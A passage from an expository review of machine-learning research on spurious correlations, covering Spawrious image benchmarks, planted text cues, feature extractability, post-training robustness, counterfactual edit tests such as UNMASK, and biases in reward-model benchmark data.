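Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet18 and ResNet50, two image networks with 18 and 50 layers that had already been through pretraining on the ImageNet photo collection. They compared standard training (ERM) with five methods intended to make models robust. CORAL, CausIRL and MMD-AAE all penalise a network for representing the environments differently, IRM is the invariance method of Arjovsky and colleagues, and Group DRO concentrates on the worst-performing group. These are the test accuracies (in %), with averages over all six versions of the challenge:

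| Method | ResNet18: one-to-one, hard | ResNet18: many-to-many, hard | ResNet18: average | ResNet50: one-to-one, hard | ResNet50: many-to-many, hard | ResNet50: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.7 | 47.0 | 63.1 | 71.3 | 58.7 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 60.9 | 52.8 | 63.5 | 77.0 | 60.9 | 72.6 |
| IRM | 63.8 | 44.5 | 60.6 | 74.9 | 60.9 | 71.9 |
| CORAL | 72.2 | 56.5 | 70.8 | 79.7 | 68.0 | 77.5 |
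| CausIRL | 71.2 | 56.3 | 70.5 | 80.4 | 68.9 | 77.2 |
| MMD-AAE | 72.6 | 58.3 | 71.9 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 70.2 |

On new pictures with the same backgrounds as in training, every method scored 98–99%. Standard training with ResNet18 therefore lost about half its accuracy on the hard many-to-many challenge, a drop that could not be predicted from the ordinary test score. That score was also no use for choosing settings. Lynch and colleagues selected their models by accuracy on held-out training data, as anyone without access to the test environment would have to.

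The ranking of methods depends on the network. MMD-AAE was the best on average with ResNet18 but barely beat standard training with ResNet50. CORAL and CausIRL did well with both networks. A vision transformer, a newer and larger type of network, averaged only about 60% with either of the two methods Lynch and colleagues tried on it.

The paper's abstract correctly says that no method exceeds 70% with ResNet50 on the hardest version. Its conclusion wrongly extends this to the "Hard-splits" in general, since all six methods exceed 71% on the hard one-to-one challenge. The best score on the medium many-to-many challenge was also below 70%, at 67.8%.

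The mistakes are good evidence that backgrounds were responsible. Classifiers tended to label bulldogs on mountains as dachshunds, the breed shown on mountains in training. If the new backgrounds had merely made the images harder to classify, the errors should have been spread more evenly across breeds.

Even so, the networks did not rely on the background alone. A rule that used only the background would be right about 94% of the time on the one-to-one training data and always wrong on the hard test, where ResNet18 scored 65.7%. In the many-to-many data, the background narrows the choice to two breeds but cannot separate them, so any network that scores 98% must have learned to use the dogs' appearance. Choosing the pair of breeds by the background and then the breed by the dog's appearance would also give 0% at test. ResNet18 scored 47%, so its predictions evidently combined the two sources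 of information in some other way.

These scores are weak evidence of how badly standard training does on a typical planted correlation. Lynch and colleagues tried many combinations of breeds and backgrounds, partly by random search, and graded them as easy, medium or hard by how well standard training did on them. They have no theory of why some combinations are harder. With ResNet18, standard training scored 72.5% on the easy many-to-many challenge and 51.4% on the medium one, although the two differ only in which backgrounds go with which breeds.

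Lynch and colleagues presented a later version of the paper at a 2025 workshop on shortcut learning. In its abstract, they omit the 70% figure and say only that robustness methods do poorly on the benchmark. Lynch et al. (2023) leave text to future work and suggest generating it with language models.

### Planting words in text

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, applied almost the same design to text. In one experiment, they inserted a token associated with a class before common words such as "the" and "of" throughout each text. The token agreed with the label in 70% of the examples in one training environment and 90% in the other, but never at test. They also made 20% of the labels wrong, so a perfect reader would agree with about 80% of them, which was also the token's average rate of agreement in training.

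With standard training, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 11.7% in judging whether Amazon book reviews were helpful, and from 81.2% to 14.7% in distinguishing thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. A rule that used only the token would score about 80% before the reversal and 0% after it, so these classifiers had learned something very close to that rule. Accuracy in sorting news articles into four topics fell less, from 81.0% to 41.7%, probably because words such as "goalkeeper" or "shares" indicate a topic more clearly than anything in a review indicates helpfulness.

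The classifier in these experiments was a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. It was a single linear layer on top of DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, and DistilBERT's weights stayed fixed. The probe could use only information that pretraining had already made easy to extract, whereas full fine-tuning can change how the model represents the text.

### Extractability and evidence

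BERT's behaviour on HANS was puzzling because probes can recover who did what to whom from its representations with over 90% accuracy. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why a model would use a less reliable feature when a reliable one is available. They proposed that which feature it uses depends on how easily it can extract each one and how often the two occur apart in the training data.

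Lovering and colleagues use a target feature t, which always determines the label, and a spurious feature s, which usually accompanies it. They start with training examples that have both features or neither, so the two are indistinguishable. They then add "s-only" examples, which have s but not t and are labeled negative. The larger the share of these examples in the training data, the stronger the evidence against using s to predict the label.

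They measure extractability by minimum description length (MDL). Imagine sending someone the labels for a dataset when that person already has the inputs. The sender trains a classifier on the first block of labels, uses its predictions to compress the next block, retrains on everything sent so far, and continues. The MDL is the total number of bits sent. A feature that a classifier learns quickly has a low MDL, because most of the labels soon become predictable. The relative extractability of the target is

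MDL(s) / MDL(t)

A value above 1 means that the target is easier to extract than the spurious feature.

In a synthetic version, the inputs were lists of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was whether the list contained a 2. When the target feature was whether the list contained a 1, the two features were about equally easy to extract, and a small neural network learned the target perfectly once 0.1% of the training examples had the spurious feature without the target. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, it was much harder to extract than the spurious feature (a ratio of 0.001), and the network kept making mistakes even when a large share of the data contradicted the shortcut.

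For sentences, Lovering and colleagues wrote grammars that produced 20 pairs of features, all for the task of telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. One pair concerns "ever", which needs a negative word in the right structural position:

| Sentence | Grammatical? | Contains a negation word? |
|---|---|---|
| No student who was wrong ever resigned. | Yes | Yes |
| The student who was not wrong ever resigned. | No | Yes |

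A model that has only learned to detect negation will accept both sentences. For each pair of features, the researchers found the lowest share of s-only examples at which a fine-tuned model became almost perfect. On a scale from −1 to 1, the rank correlation between this share and relative extractability was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pretrained language model. The models generally needed fewer counterexamples when the target was easier to extract. For some pairs in which the target was the easier feature, T5 learned it without any counterexamples.

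This strongly supports the hypothesis, with two qualifications. Lovering and colleagues point out that they did not show causation, which would require changing a feature's extractability and showing that the model's use of it changes too. They also computed MDL by training all of each classifier's weights. Both sides of the correlation therefore measure how quickly a network learns something, so we should expect some agreement between them.

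Pretraining can change which features a model favours, even if it does not change which ones the model represents. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) pretrained versions of RoBERTa on between one million and one billion words. The versions with little pretraining could already represent simple grammatical features, but they strongly favoured surface features when fine-tuned on ambiguous data. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that models also favour easily extracted features when they are fine-tuned with reinforcement learning instead of labelled examples.

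### Three ways of post-training a chat model

The models in these experiments choose a label, but developers now mostly train models to write answers. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted cues in answers and compared three training methods on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour a chosen answer over a rejected one, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains it on answers marked individually as good or bad.

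In one of the nine datasets, the chosen answers to questions about a passage contained a date and the rejected ones did not. In another, the correct solutions to arithmetic problems all fell between 1 and 5. Shuieh and colleagues achieved this by adding steps to the problems, such as dividing a number of baseball cards by 20. They applied each pattern to either 10% or 90% of the training data and then tested the models on ordinary questions. The table shows accuracy at 10% and at 90% (in %), averaged over the three models:

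| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: certain words in correct solutions | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Arithmetic: correct answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Passage questions: certain words in correct answers | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Passage questions: date in correct answers | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
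| Passage questions: answer located late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Passage questions: correct answer is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Following instructions: answers use a three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

On the other two instruction datasets, most models scored close to zero at both levels, so they reveal nothing about robustness.

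Most of these changes are small, and several are increases. The largest drop is unsurprising, because a model that imitates "no answer" 90% of the time will give that reply too often. Stable accuracy does not prove that a model ignored a cue, because these tests don't reverse the cue. For example, a model that had learned to put a date in every answer could still get the answers right.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods suit arithmetic and SFT suits questions about passages. The evidence for this is weak because the training settings also differed. SFT made three passes over the data, while DPO and KTO made one, and SFT's learning rate was four to seven times higher. The DPO and KTO scores may have stayed steady mainly because training changed those models less. Scores for the original Llama models would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report any.

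### One strength score per feature

A study from August 2026 compared 37 features of text to find out which ones classifiers are more likely to learn. In one case, the training data contained only Spanish code, labelled X, and English prose, labelled Y. A classifier could fit these data perfectly by distinguishing either Spanish from English or code from prose. Tests on Spanish prose and English code showed that it had learned to distinguish the languages.

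The 37 features included formal style, emotional tone, lying, harmful advice, flattery and planted strings such as "xq7#Kp2v". Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the intended features. Of the 666 possible pairs of features, 663 were workable. The author trained on each pair in both directions (Spanish code against English prose, then Spanish prose against English code), which made 1,326 contests. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. The author either fine-tuned all its weights or trained a linear probe on its activations, averaged over the passage.

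The outcome of a contest between features A and B is the average log-odds, over the two kinds of held-out passage, that the classifier follows A instead of B. The unit is the nat, so 3 nats means odds of about 20 to 1. A single strength score s for each feature predicts these outcomes well:

outcome(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

Chess ratings work in much the same way: the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. The author left out one pair at a time, fitted the scores to the rest and predicted the missing winner. This was correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes.

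Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with similar-looking digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, flattery, harmful advice and references to being an AI were among the weakest. One classifier was trained on data in which lying and emotional language always occurred together. Given an unemotional passage claiming that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides, it gave odds of about 270 to 1 in favor of the unemotional class, though every sentence in the passage was false.

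A small model may often fail to recognise a lie, which would make lying a weak feature for reasons unrelated to any preference. Results for a 27-billion-parameter model partly fit this explanation. Fine-tuning strengthened all the safety-related features, but only harmful advice became much stronger.

For probes, there is a simple geometric reason why one score per feature is enough. Let m be the average activation over all passages, and suppose that being in Spanish shifts it by a vector a and containing code shifts it by b, while English and prose shift it by −a and −b. The two training classes then have averages of m + a + b and m − a − b. A probe trained to separate them will point roughly along a + b. Spanish prose lies at m + a − b, so its score relative to the midpoint is

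(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|²

If language shifts the activations more than code does, the score is positive and the probe follows language. The strength of a feature is therefore about |a|², the squared size of its effect on the activations. This account fits the measured strengths well for probes but much less well for fine-tuning, which was far more sensitive to short planted strings than their effect on the average activation would suggest. The two rankings of features had a rank correlation of only 0.63.

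The same difference appears when the training prompt names the intended feature, for example by asking for a judgement of how many specific figures a passage contains, "ignoring every other property of the text". This usually moved fine-tuned models towards the named feature, but it barely moved the probes. The instruction changed the model's answers but had little effect on how the model represented the passage, which is what an averaged probe depends on. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) also changes what a model learns by changing the training prompt, but its prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour.

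Making a feature more blatant had a similar effect. For instance, filling a passage with lies instead of including one or two shifted results towards the losing feature by an average of 3.7 nats in fine-tuning but 0.22 in probing. This reversed 58% of the near-ties in fine-tuning but none of the decisive results, which were 10 to 30 nats apart.

Counterexamples helped too, as they did for Lovering and colleagues. The author added a whole third group of passages to the training data, for example English code with the label for code, and tested on the fourth group. The classifier then followed the intended feature in 69% of cases, but it consistently failed when the gap in strength exceeded about 12.7 nats. When the author added fewer counterexamples, their number mattered more than their share of the data. Lovering and colleagues could not have separated number from share, because their sentence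 experiments all started from the same 2,000 examples.

A single score does not capture all of the results. A classifier trained on confident, happy passages and hedged, sad ones relied on mood, but one trained on confident, sad passages and hedged, happy ones relied on confidence. When two features were nearly equal in strength, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave almost every input the same label. Probes and fine-tuning also agreed less when there were six correlated features instead of two.

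AI agents did most of the work in this study. The author checked their reports and spot-checked the main numbers but did not review the code in detail. The author thinks at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, puts the chance that the overall picture is right at about 80%, and worries most about the quality of the generated passages. The probe ranking was almost identical in four other models (rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99), and the fine-tuning ranking was similar (0.82 to 0.92). This is reassuring, but errors in the passages would affect every model in the same way.

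### Planted cues and natural ones

These experiments show what a model does with a correlation of a given strength. They can't show how common or how strong such correlations are in real data, because the experimenter chooses both, and the choices are often extreme. In every version of Spawrious, at least 87% of the training pictures have a background that helps to identify the breed, and in the main contests of the August 2026 study, the two features were perfectly correlated in training. In contrast, McCoy and colleagues found that every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise in about 2,400 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, or 0.6%.

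Planted cues also tend to be simpler than natural ones. Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted tokens do not capture gradual differences in style or word choice, so they ran two more experiments with the same kind of classifier and more realistic cues. In one, they inserted the name Morgan Freeman mostly into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler mostly into negative ones. With standard training, the classifier scored 75.9% on unaltered reviews, 87.0% when the inserted name matched the sentiment and 57.4% when it did not.

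The other experiment used a correlation that exists in real biographies, between a person's gender and profession. Grunenwald and colleagues paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one, and set the strength of the correlation by choosing which biographies to include. Gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. For the test, they reversed the correlation completely. Accuracy was 8.4% for attorneys and paralegals but 77.3% for rappers and paralegals. The cue and its strength were the same for both pairs, so the loss of accuracy must also depend on how hard the professions are to tell apart.

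Researchers cannot plant a correlation in data that a developer has already used to train a modern model, so they have planted cues in the examples given in a prompt or looked for natural correlations after training. For example, *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* sorts real animal photos by background to test CLIP, a family of models that match images with text.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions about images that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, out of 55,911. The researchers asked GPT-4o which of these mistakes a misleading feature might explain, such as an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny scene. They checked its suggestions by hand and generated new images with and without the feature. They kept a case only if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three leading models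 by 30 points or more, which left 124 cases. That is about 1% of the mistakes, but it is not an estimate of how often spurious correlations cause errors, because the process could easily miss cases that GPT-4o did not suggest.

On the original 124 questions, all 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The best, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 35.0%, compared with 78% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Some of this gap arises because the questions were chosen from those GPT-4o had got wrong. The best score on the generated images, which are a fairer test, was 50.5%.

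Fine-tuning on the generated images with misleading features raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 35.2% to 78.4% on kinds of correlation absent from the fine-tuning data. But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points. An umbrella usually does indicate rain, and a model trained not to rely on such clues will sometimes fail to use a helpful one.

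## Editing inputs to test which cues a classifier uses

Natural cues are harder to test than planted ones because many features of a real dataset vary together. A cue may predict the label in the training data even though the model relies on other evidence. Srikanth and Rudinger found this with RoBERTa and the cues in NLI hypotheses.

Comparing a model's outputs on texts with and without a cue also fails to show whether the model uses that cue. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset in which texts with negative sentiment also tend to have more typos. Comparing average outputs by sentiment would therefore measure the effect of typos as well, and could show a large effect in a model that ignored sentiment completely. The remedy is to change only the feature in question in a given text and see whether the output changes.

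### Edits that keep the label and edits that change it

In *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) distinguish invariance tests from sensitivity tests. An invariance test changes something that should not affect the label, so the prediction should stay the same. For example, rewriting a patient's record in the style of another hospital should not change the predicted diagnosis. A sensitivity test makes a small change that reverses the correct label, so the prediction should change too.

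Srikanth and Rudinger made edits of the latter kind. In one example, the hypothesis describes a little girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a green field, which made the hypothesis a contradiction. They changed the premise to put her in the Sahara, which made the hypothesis an entailment. The hypothesis itself stayed the same, so a model that read only the hypothesis would give the same answer both times and be wrong at least once.

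An edit can easily change more than its author intended. In an early set of invariance tests, *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) added "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in MNLI's development set. The addition is true whatever the premise, so the correct label stays the same. Six models that predate BERT lost 23 points of accuracy on average, probably mostly because the extra words made the hypothesis less similar to the premise. Reliance on "not" would have led the models to wrongly answer "contradiction" more often, but they answered "neutral" more often instead. Adding "and true is true", which contains no negation, also lowered their accuracy by about 17 points.

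Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made sensitivity tests for ten datasets. Experts on each dataset edited test items by hand, usually so as to change the label, without using a model to guide them. In a dataset of arguments, for instance, they changed a claim about whether uniforms should be "worn" at school to whether they should be "banned", which turned an argument against the claim into an argument for it. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. A model's consistency is the share of sets in which it gets every item right (all figures in %):

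| Task | Model | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Arguments for or against a claim | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Yes/no questions | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Attaching a phrase to the right word | Parser using ELMo | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets. On film reviews, they scored 94.3% on the original items and 93.9% on the edited ones, so the edits did not make the task harder for people.

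The last row of the table comes from sentences such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders", where the final phrase modifies "talks". Changing that phrase to "with great urgency" makes it modify "demanded". The parser was rarely right about both versions, apparently because it relied on the words "demanded talks with" and largely ignored what followed. Most failures on contrast sets, however, do not show which cue was responsible. Gardner and colleagues also warn that passing proves little, since nobody can write every relevant edit.

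### How UNMASK proposes and tests cues

The experts who wrote contrast sets had to decide what to edit. Ravuru and Srivastava automated both that decision and the editing in *UNMASK* (August 2026).

GPT-4o first reads batches of examples from a sample of 5,000 MNLI training pairs, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair. One rule returns true when the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code for errors, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty rules. Removing duplicates and rules that still did not work reduced the initial 625 candidates to 172.

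A program then checks which rules predict a label. For each rule and label, it counts the pairs in a two-by-two table by whether the rule is true and whether the label is present. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a table at least as lopsided as this one if the rule and the label were unrelated. The program corrects for running hundreds of tests by limiting the expected share of false discoveries. It also requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5, meaning the odds of the label are at least 1.5 times as high when the rule is true as when it is false. A rule must pass again on the 30% of the sample that the program set aside. The program ranks the surviving rules by strength, frequency and precision, and keeps ten.

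The next step is the first to involve a classifier. It tests each cue on pairs where the cue is present but its usual label is wrong, such as pairs with high word overlap that are not entailed. A cue passes if the classifier gives the usual label more often on these pairs than on pairs without the cue. All ten cues passed for both BERT and RoBERTa. This test is still correlational, because pairs that share a cue may also share another feature that causes the errors.

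The final step is the edit. GPT-4o rewrites a pair so that the rule becomes false but the correct label stays the same. A program confirms that the rule is now false, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without being told the intended answer. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. For a cue whose usual label is y, the effect of an accepted edit is

Δp = p(y | edited pair) − p(y | original pair)

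where p is the classifier's probability. The formula printed in the paper has the edited pair in both terms, which would make every effect zero. Ravuru and Srivastava count a cue as used if the average Δp is below −3 percentage points and a paired t-test, which compares the average change with its variation across pairs, is significant at the 1% level.

### Results for BERT and RoBERTa

BERT used nine of the ten cues by this standard, and RoBERTa used six. The cues each model used were the same across three training runs.

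| Cue | Usual label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average Δp (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | Used | Used |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.2 | 188 | −13.2 | Used | Used |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.1 | 141 | −11.4 | Used | Used |
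| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | Used | Used |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | 152 | −8.6 | Used | Used |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | Used | Used |
| Words such as "all" or "never" in both sentences, but negative ones in only one | Contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 | Used | Not confirmed |
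| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise; "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | Used | Not confirmed |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise; "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | 75 | −6.7 | Used | Not confirmed |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise; "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

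The paper does not specify which model the Δp column describes. It must be BERT, because RoBERTa's changes were smaller than 3 points for the three cues that only BERT used.

Reducing word overlap while keeping the label lowered BERT's probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 points on average, which is evidence HANS could not provide.

The results suggest that RoBERTa depends less than BERT on particular combinations of words. Ravuru and Srivastava describe RoBERTa as "immune" to the three contradiction cues that only BERT used, but this is too strong because each test had only 47 to 78 pairs. RoBERTa also responded to the broader negation cue, which had 421 pairs, so it does not ignore negation in general.

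The cue in the last row has the highest odds ratio, and the paper cites it as evidence that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. The principle is right, but this cue is a poor example. Its average effect on BERT, −7.4 points, is larger than those of two cues that passed, and it failed because there were only 27 edited pairs. The paper's appendix puts the chance of detecting an effect of the observed size at 34% with a 5% significance level, and the chance is lower at the 1% level the pipeline requires. The odds ratio is also unreliable, because the reported percentages imply that only about six pairs in the set-aside data matched the rule, five of them contradictions.

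In the sentiment task, the pipeline found ten predictive rules in each of two film-review datasets. Each rule was a list of words such as "superb" or "terrible". Thirteen of the 20 rules occurred often enough to test on BERT, and none of those passed. The average change was −0.3 points on one dataset and −0.7 on the other. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the correct result, because sentiment words are what the task is about.

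The result shows that BERT does not depend on these exact words when the review contains other evidence for the same label. It does not show that BERT ignores them, because the edits had to preserve the sentiment. GPT-4o could remove "superb" only if the rest of the review, or some new wording, still expressed praise. The result is also some evidence that rewriting by GPT-4o does not always lower a classifier's confidence.

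A positive result shows that a classifier uses a cue, but someone still has to decide whether it should. On a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, removing insults such as "idiot" lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, the largest effect of any cue. BERT clearly relies on insults to identify toxicity, but a competent moderator would too.

### What else an edit changes

The paper's worked example is a pair about temples in Nepal. In the original hypothesis, "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form" because "no one knows" the style. In the edited version, the temples "cannot" take that form because the style is "unknown". By the paper's count, this edit removes four cues, including negation in the hypothesis. But the rule for negation lists "can't" and not "cannot", so the edited sentence passes the check while still containing a negation. Feder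 and colleagues had warned of a similar problem, that people or programs told to rewrite NLI examples without negation may find another shortcut.

In this case, the edit removed less than intended, but other edits remove too much. When several cues occur in one pair, the GPT-4o edit is meant to remove them all, so Δp measures their joint effect. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that Δp is therefore an upper bound on each cue's effect. In the toxicity data, removing interjections along with other cues lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 points, but removing interjections alone did not have a statistically significant effect (p = 0.068).

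An edit can also change the correct label. A human reviewer checked 50 accepted NLI edits and judged that 45 kept the label. The other five were borderline, with changes such as "never" to "rarely". Suppose, as a worst case, that one edit in ten changes the label and that BERT correctly lowers its probability for the old label from 90% to 10%. The average Δp would then be −8 points even if BERT did not use the cue. That is about as large as most of the contradiction effects but smaller than the overlap effects.

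Even a harmless rewrite could lower the average, because the pairs chosen for editing already had the cue's usual label. BERT was presumably confident about many of them, and a probability near 100% can fall much further than it can rise. Rewriting the same pairs just as heavily while keeping the cue, then subtracting the resulting change, could test for this. UNMASK includes no such comparison, which "and true is true" provided for "and false is not true".

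Reber and colleagues have a different correction, which is to rewrite the text twice. They demonstrated it on a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers according to how much people are expected to like them. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and asked GPT-4o to change only whether each review did so. GPT-4o fixed the typos as well:

| Version of one review | Begins with a vowel? | Typos? | Reward |
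|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewritten | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewritten back | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Because GPT-4o has cleaned up both rewrites, comparing them gives the correct effect of beginning with a vowel, which is zero. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

The correction works on average if GPT-4o makes the same kinds of unintended change in both directions, and if those changes simply add to or subtract from the score. These assumptions are plausible for typos but less so for word overlap, since putting shared words back into a hypothesis may alter it in different ways from taking them out.

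### Cues that no one proposes

UNMASK uses GPT-4o to write the edits and Qwen3-32B to judge them, partly because language models tend to favour their own output. The two models could still share a weakness. For example, if Qwen3-32B associated negation with contradiction, it would tend to reject valid edits that expressed a contradiction without negation. The human reviewer saw only accepted edits, so could not have noticed these mistaken rejections. Qwen3-32B agreed with the majority of human annotators 80% of the time on a set of NLI pairs chosen because people disagree about them.

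The pipeline can only find cues that a language model proposes and can express as code, which rules out most differences of topic and style. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the first two stages with another model, gpt-oss-120b, and eight of its ten final cues resembled GPT-4o's. This agreement is encouraging, but both models could still have missed the same cues. Finding overlap, negation and length in MNLI is also an easy test of discovery, because researchers had been writing about these cues since 2018 and GPT-4o's training data very probably included some of their papers.

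### A case study with preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two stages on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models that contains good ("chosen") and bad ("rejected") answers to the same prompts. Some of the strongest patterns were:

| Part of the benchmark | Pattern in the answer | Usual status | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusal, when the prompt mentions personal information | Chosen | 161 |
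| Safety | Apologetic words | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Mathematics | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Staying on topic | Over 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Several equally good answers | Names of Harry Potter's school houses | Chosen | 3.6 |
| Factual accuracy | Section headings | Chosen | 2.8 |

In the part that tests whether answers follow precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns was significant.

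The paper says that the pipeline "recovers known reward-model biases", but it tested no reward model on these data, so the patterns describe the benchmark. Some may be legitimate, since declining to reveal personal information is often the right answer. The opening phrase in the mathematics answers looks more like an accident of which chatbots wrote them. A reward model that favoured this phrase would score higher on the benchmark regardless of whether the mathematics was correct, but only editing the answers could show whether a particular reward model favours it.

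He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, carried out such edits on three reward models. A language model compares two answers and suggests which feature led the reward model to score one higher. Both answers are then rewritten, adding that feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The suggestion passes only if the lower-scoring answer's score rises and the higher-scoring answer's score falls. GPT-4o's suggestions passed 35% to 38% of the time. Suggestions from models that He and colleagues trained for this task, using the outcomes of earlier edits, passed 38% to 48% of the time.

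Clumsy rewrites may explain some failures, but a plausible account of what a model rewards is evidently not reliable without a test. Reber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the common claim that reward models favour length. The effect of length was much smaller in their double-rewrite estimates than in simple comparisons of long and short answers, so much of the apparent preference may come from other qualities that long answers tend to have.

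## Changing the training to remove reliance on cues

Editing inputs can show that a classifier uses a cue, but not why it learned to. Attempts to remove the reliance help explain why, because each one changes a suspected cause. For example, if the same network stops using a cue when trained on new data, the old data were at least partly responsible. Adding pairs like those in HANS to MNLI tested this, but it required writing templates for each construction. Other remedies address many cues at once, some by changing the data and others by changing the loss.

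### Reweighting thousands of words

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried to weaken the link between every common word and the labels. They kept all the training examples but gave each one a weight qᵢ, which multiplies its loss. They chose the weights so that, for every word w and label y,

(total weight of examples containing w with label y) / (total weight of examples containing w) ≈ 1/K

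where K is the number of labels. They included all words that occur in at least 100 training examples. Besides SNLI, they used QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and QQP, where it is to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. The table shows the average deviation from an even split, along with a similar measure for 200 randomly chosen word pairs:

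| Dataset | Words balanced | Single words: before | Single words: after | Word pairs: before | Word pairs: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

On MNLI, the method made single words more skewed (0.022 before and 0.084 after), perhaps because they were nearly balanced to begin with.

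To test the trained models, Serrano and colleagues took the 50 most skewed words for each label. They split the test examples containing these words into those with the word's usual label and those with a different one. A model that had not learned the skew should be about equally accurate on both. RoBERTa models fine-tuned on the reweighted SNLI and QQP were still significantly more accurate on the usual labels (p ≤ 0.000012 in every run). On QNLI, the evidence of bias was weak before reweighting and disappeared afterward. Small networks trained from scratch on the reweighted data were biased on all three datasets, so pretraining cannot be the whole explanation.

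One reason the bias survived may be that balancing single words made word pairs more skewed, and a network can learn from pairs. Another may be that giving the exceptions more weight does not add variety to them. In SNLI, 2,368 training examples with "nobody" are contradictions and 13 are not. Balancing this word alone would require giving each of the 13 about 364 times the weight of a contradiction. A large network can memorise 13 sentences, much as the classifier in Puli and colleagues' experiment memorised its exceptions.

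Serrano and colleagues conclude that altering the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to reduce bias in models. Their results support this for reweighting but don't show how much bias remained, because a p-value measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. Examples with unusual labels may also be harder or more often mislabelled, which would lower even an unbiased model's accuracy on them. On SNLI, reweighting reduced the average skew of single words by only about 30%.

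### Generating new exceptions

If exceptions are too few and too similar, a language model can write more. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, did this as follows:

1. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early text-generating model, to write a premise, then a label, then a hypothesis to match.
2. They discarded a generated pair if a RoBERTa classifier trained on the original dataset gave its label a low probability.
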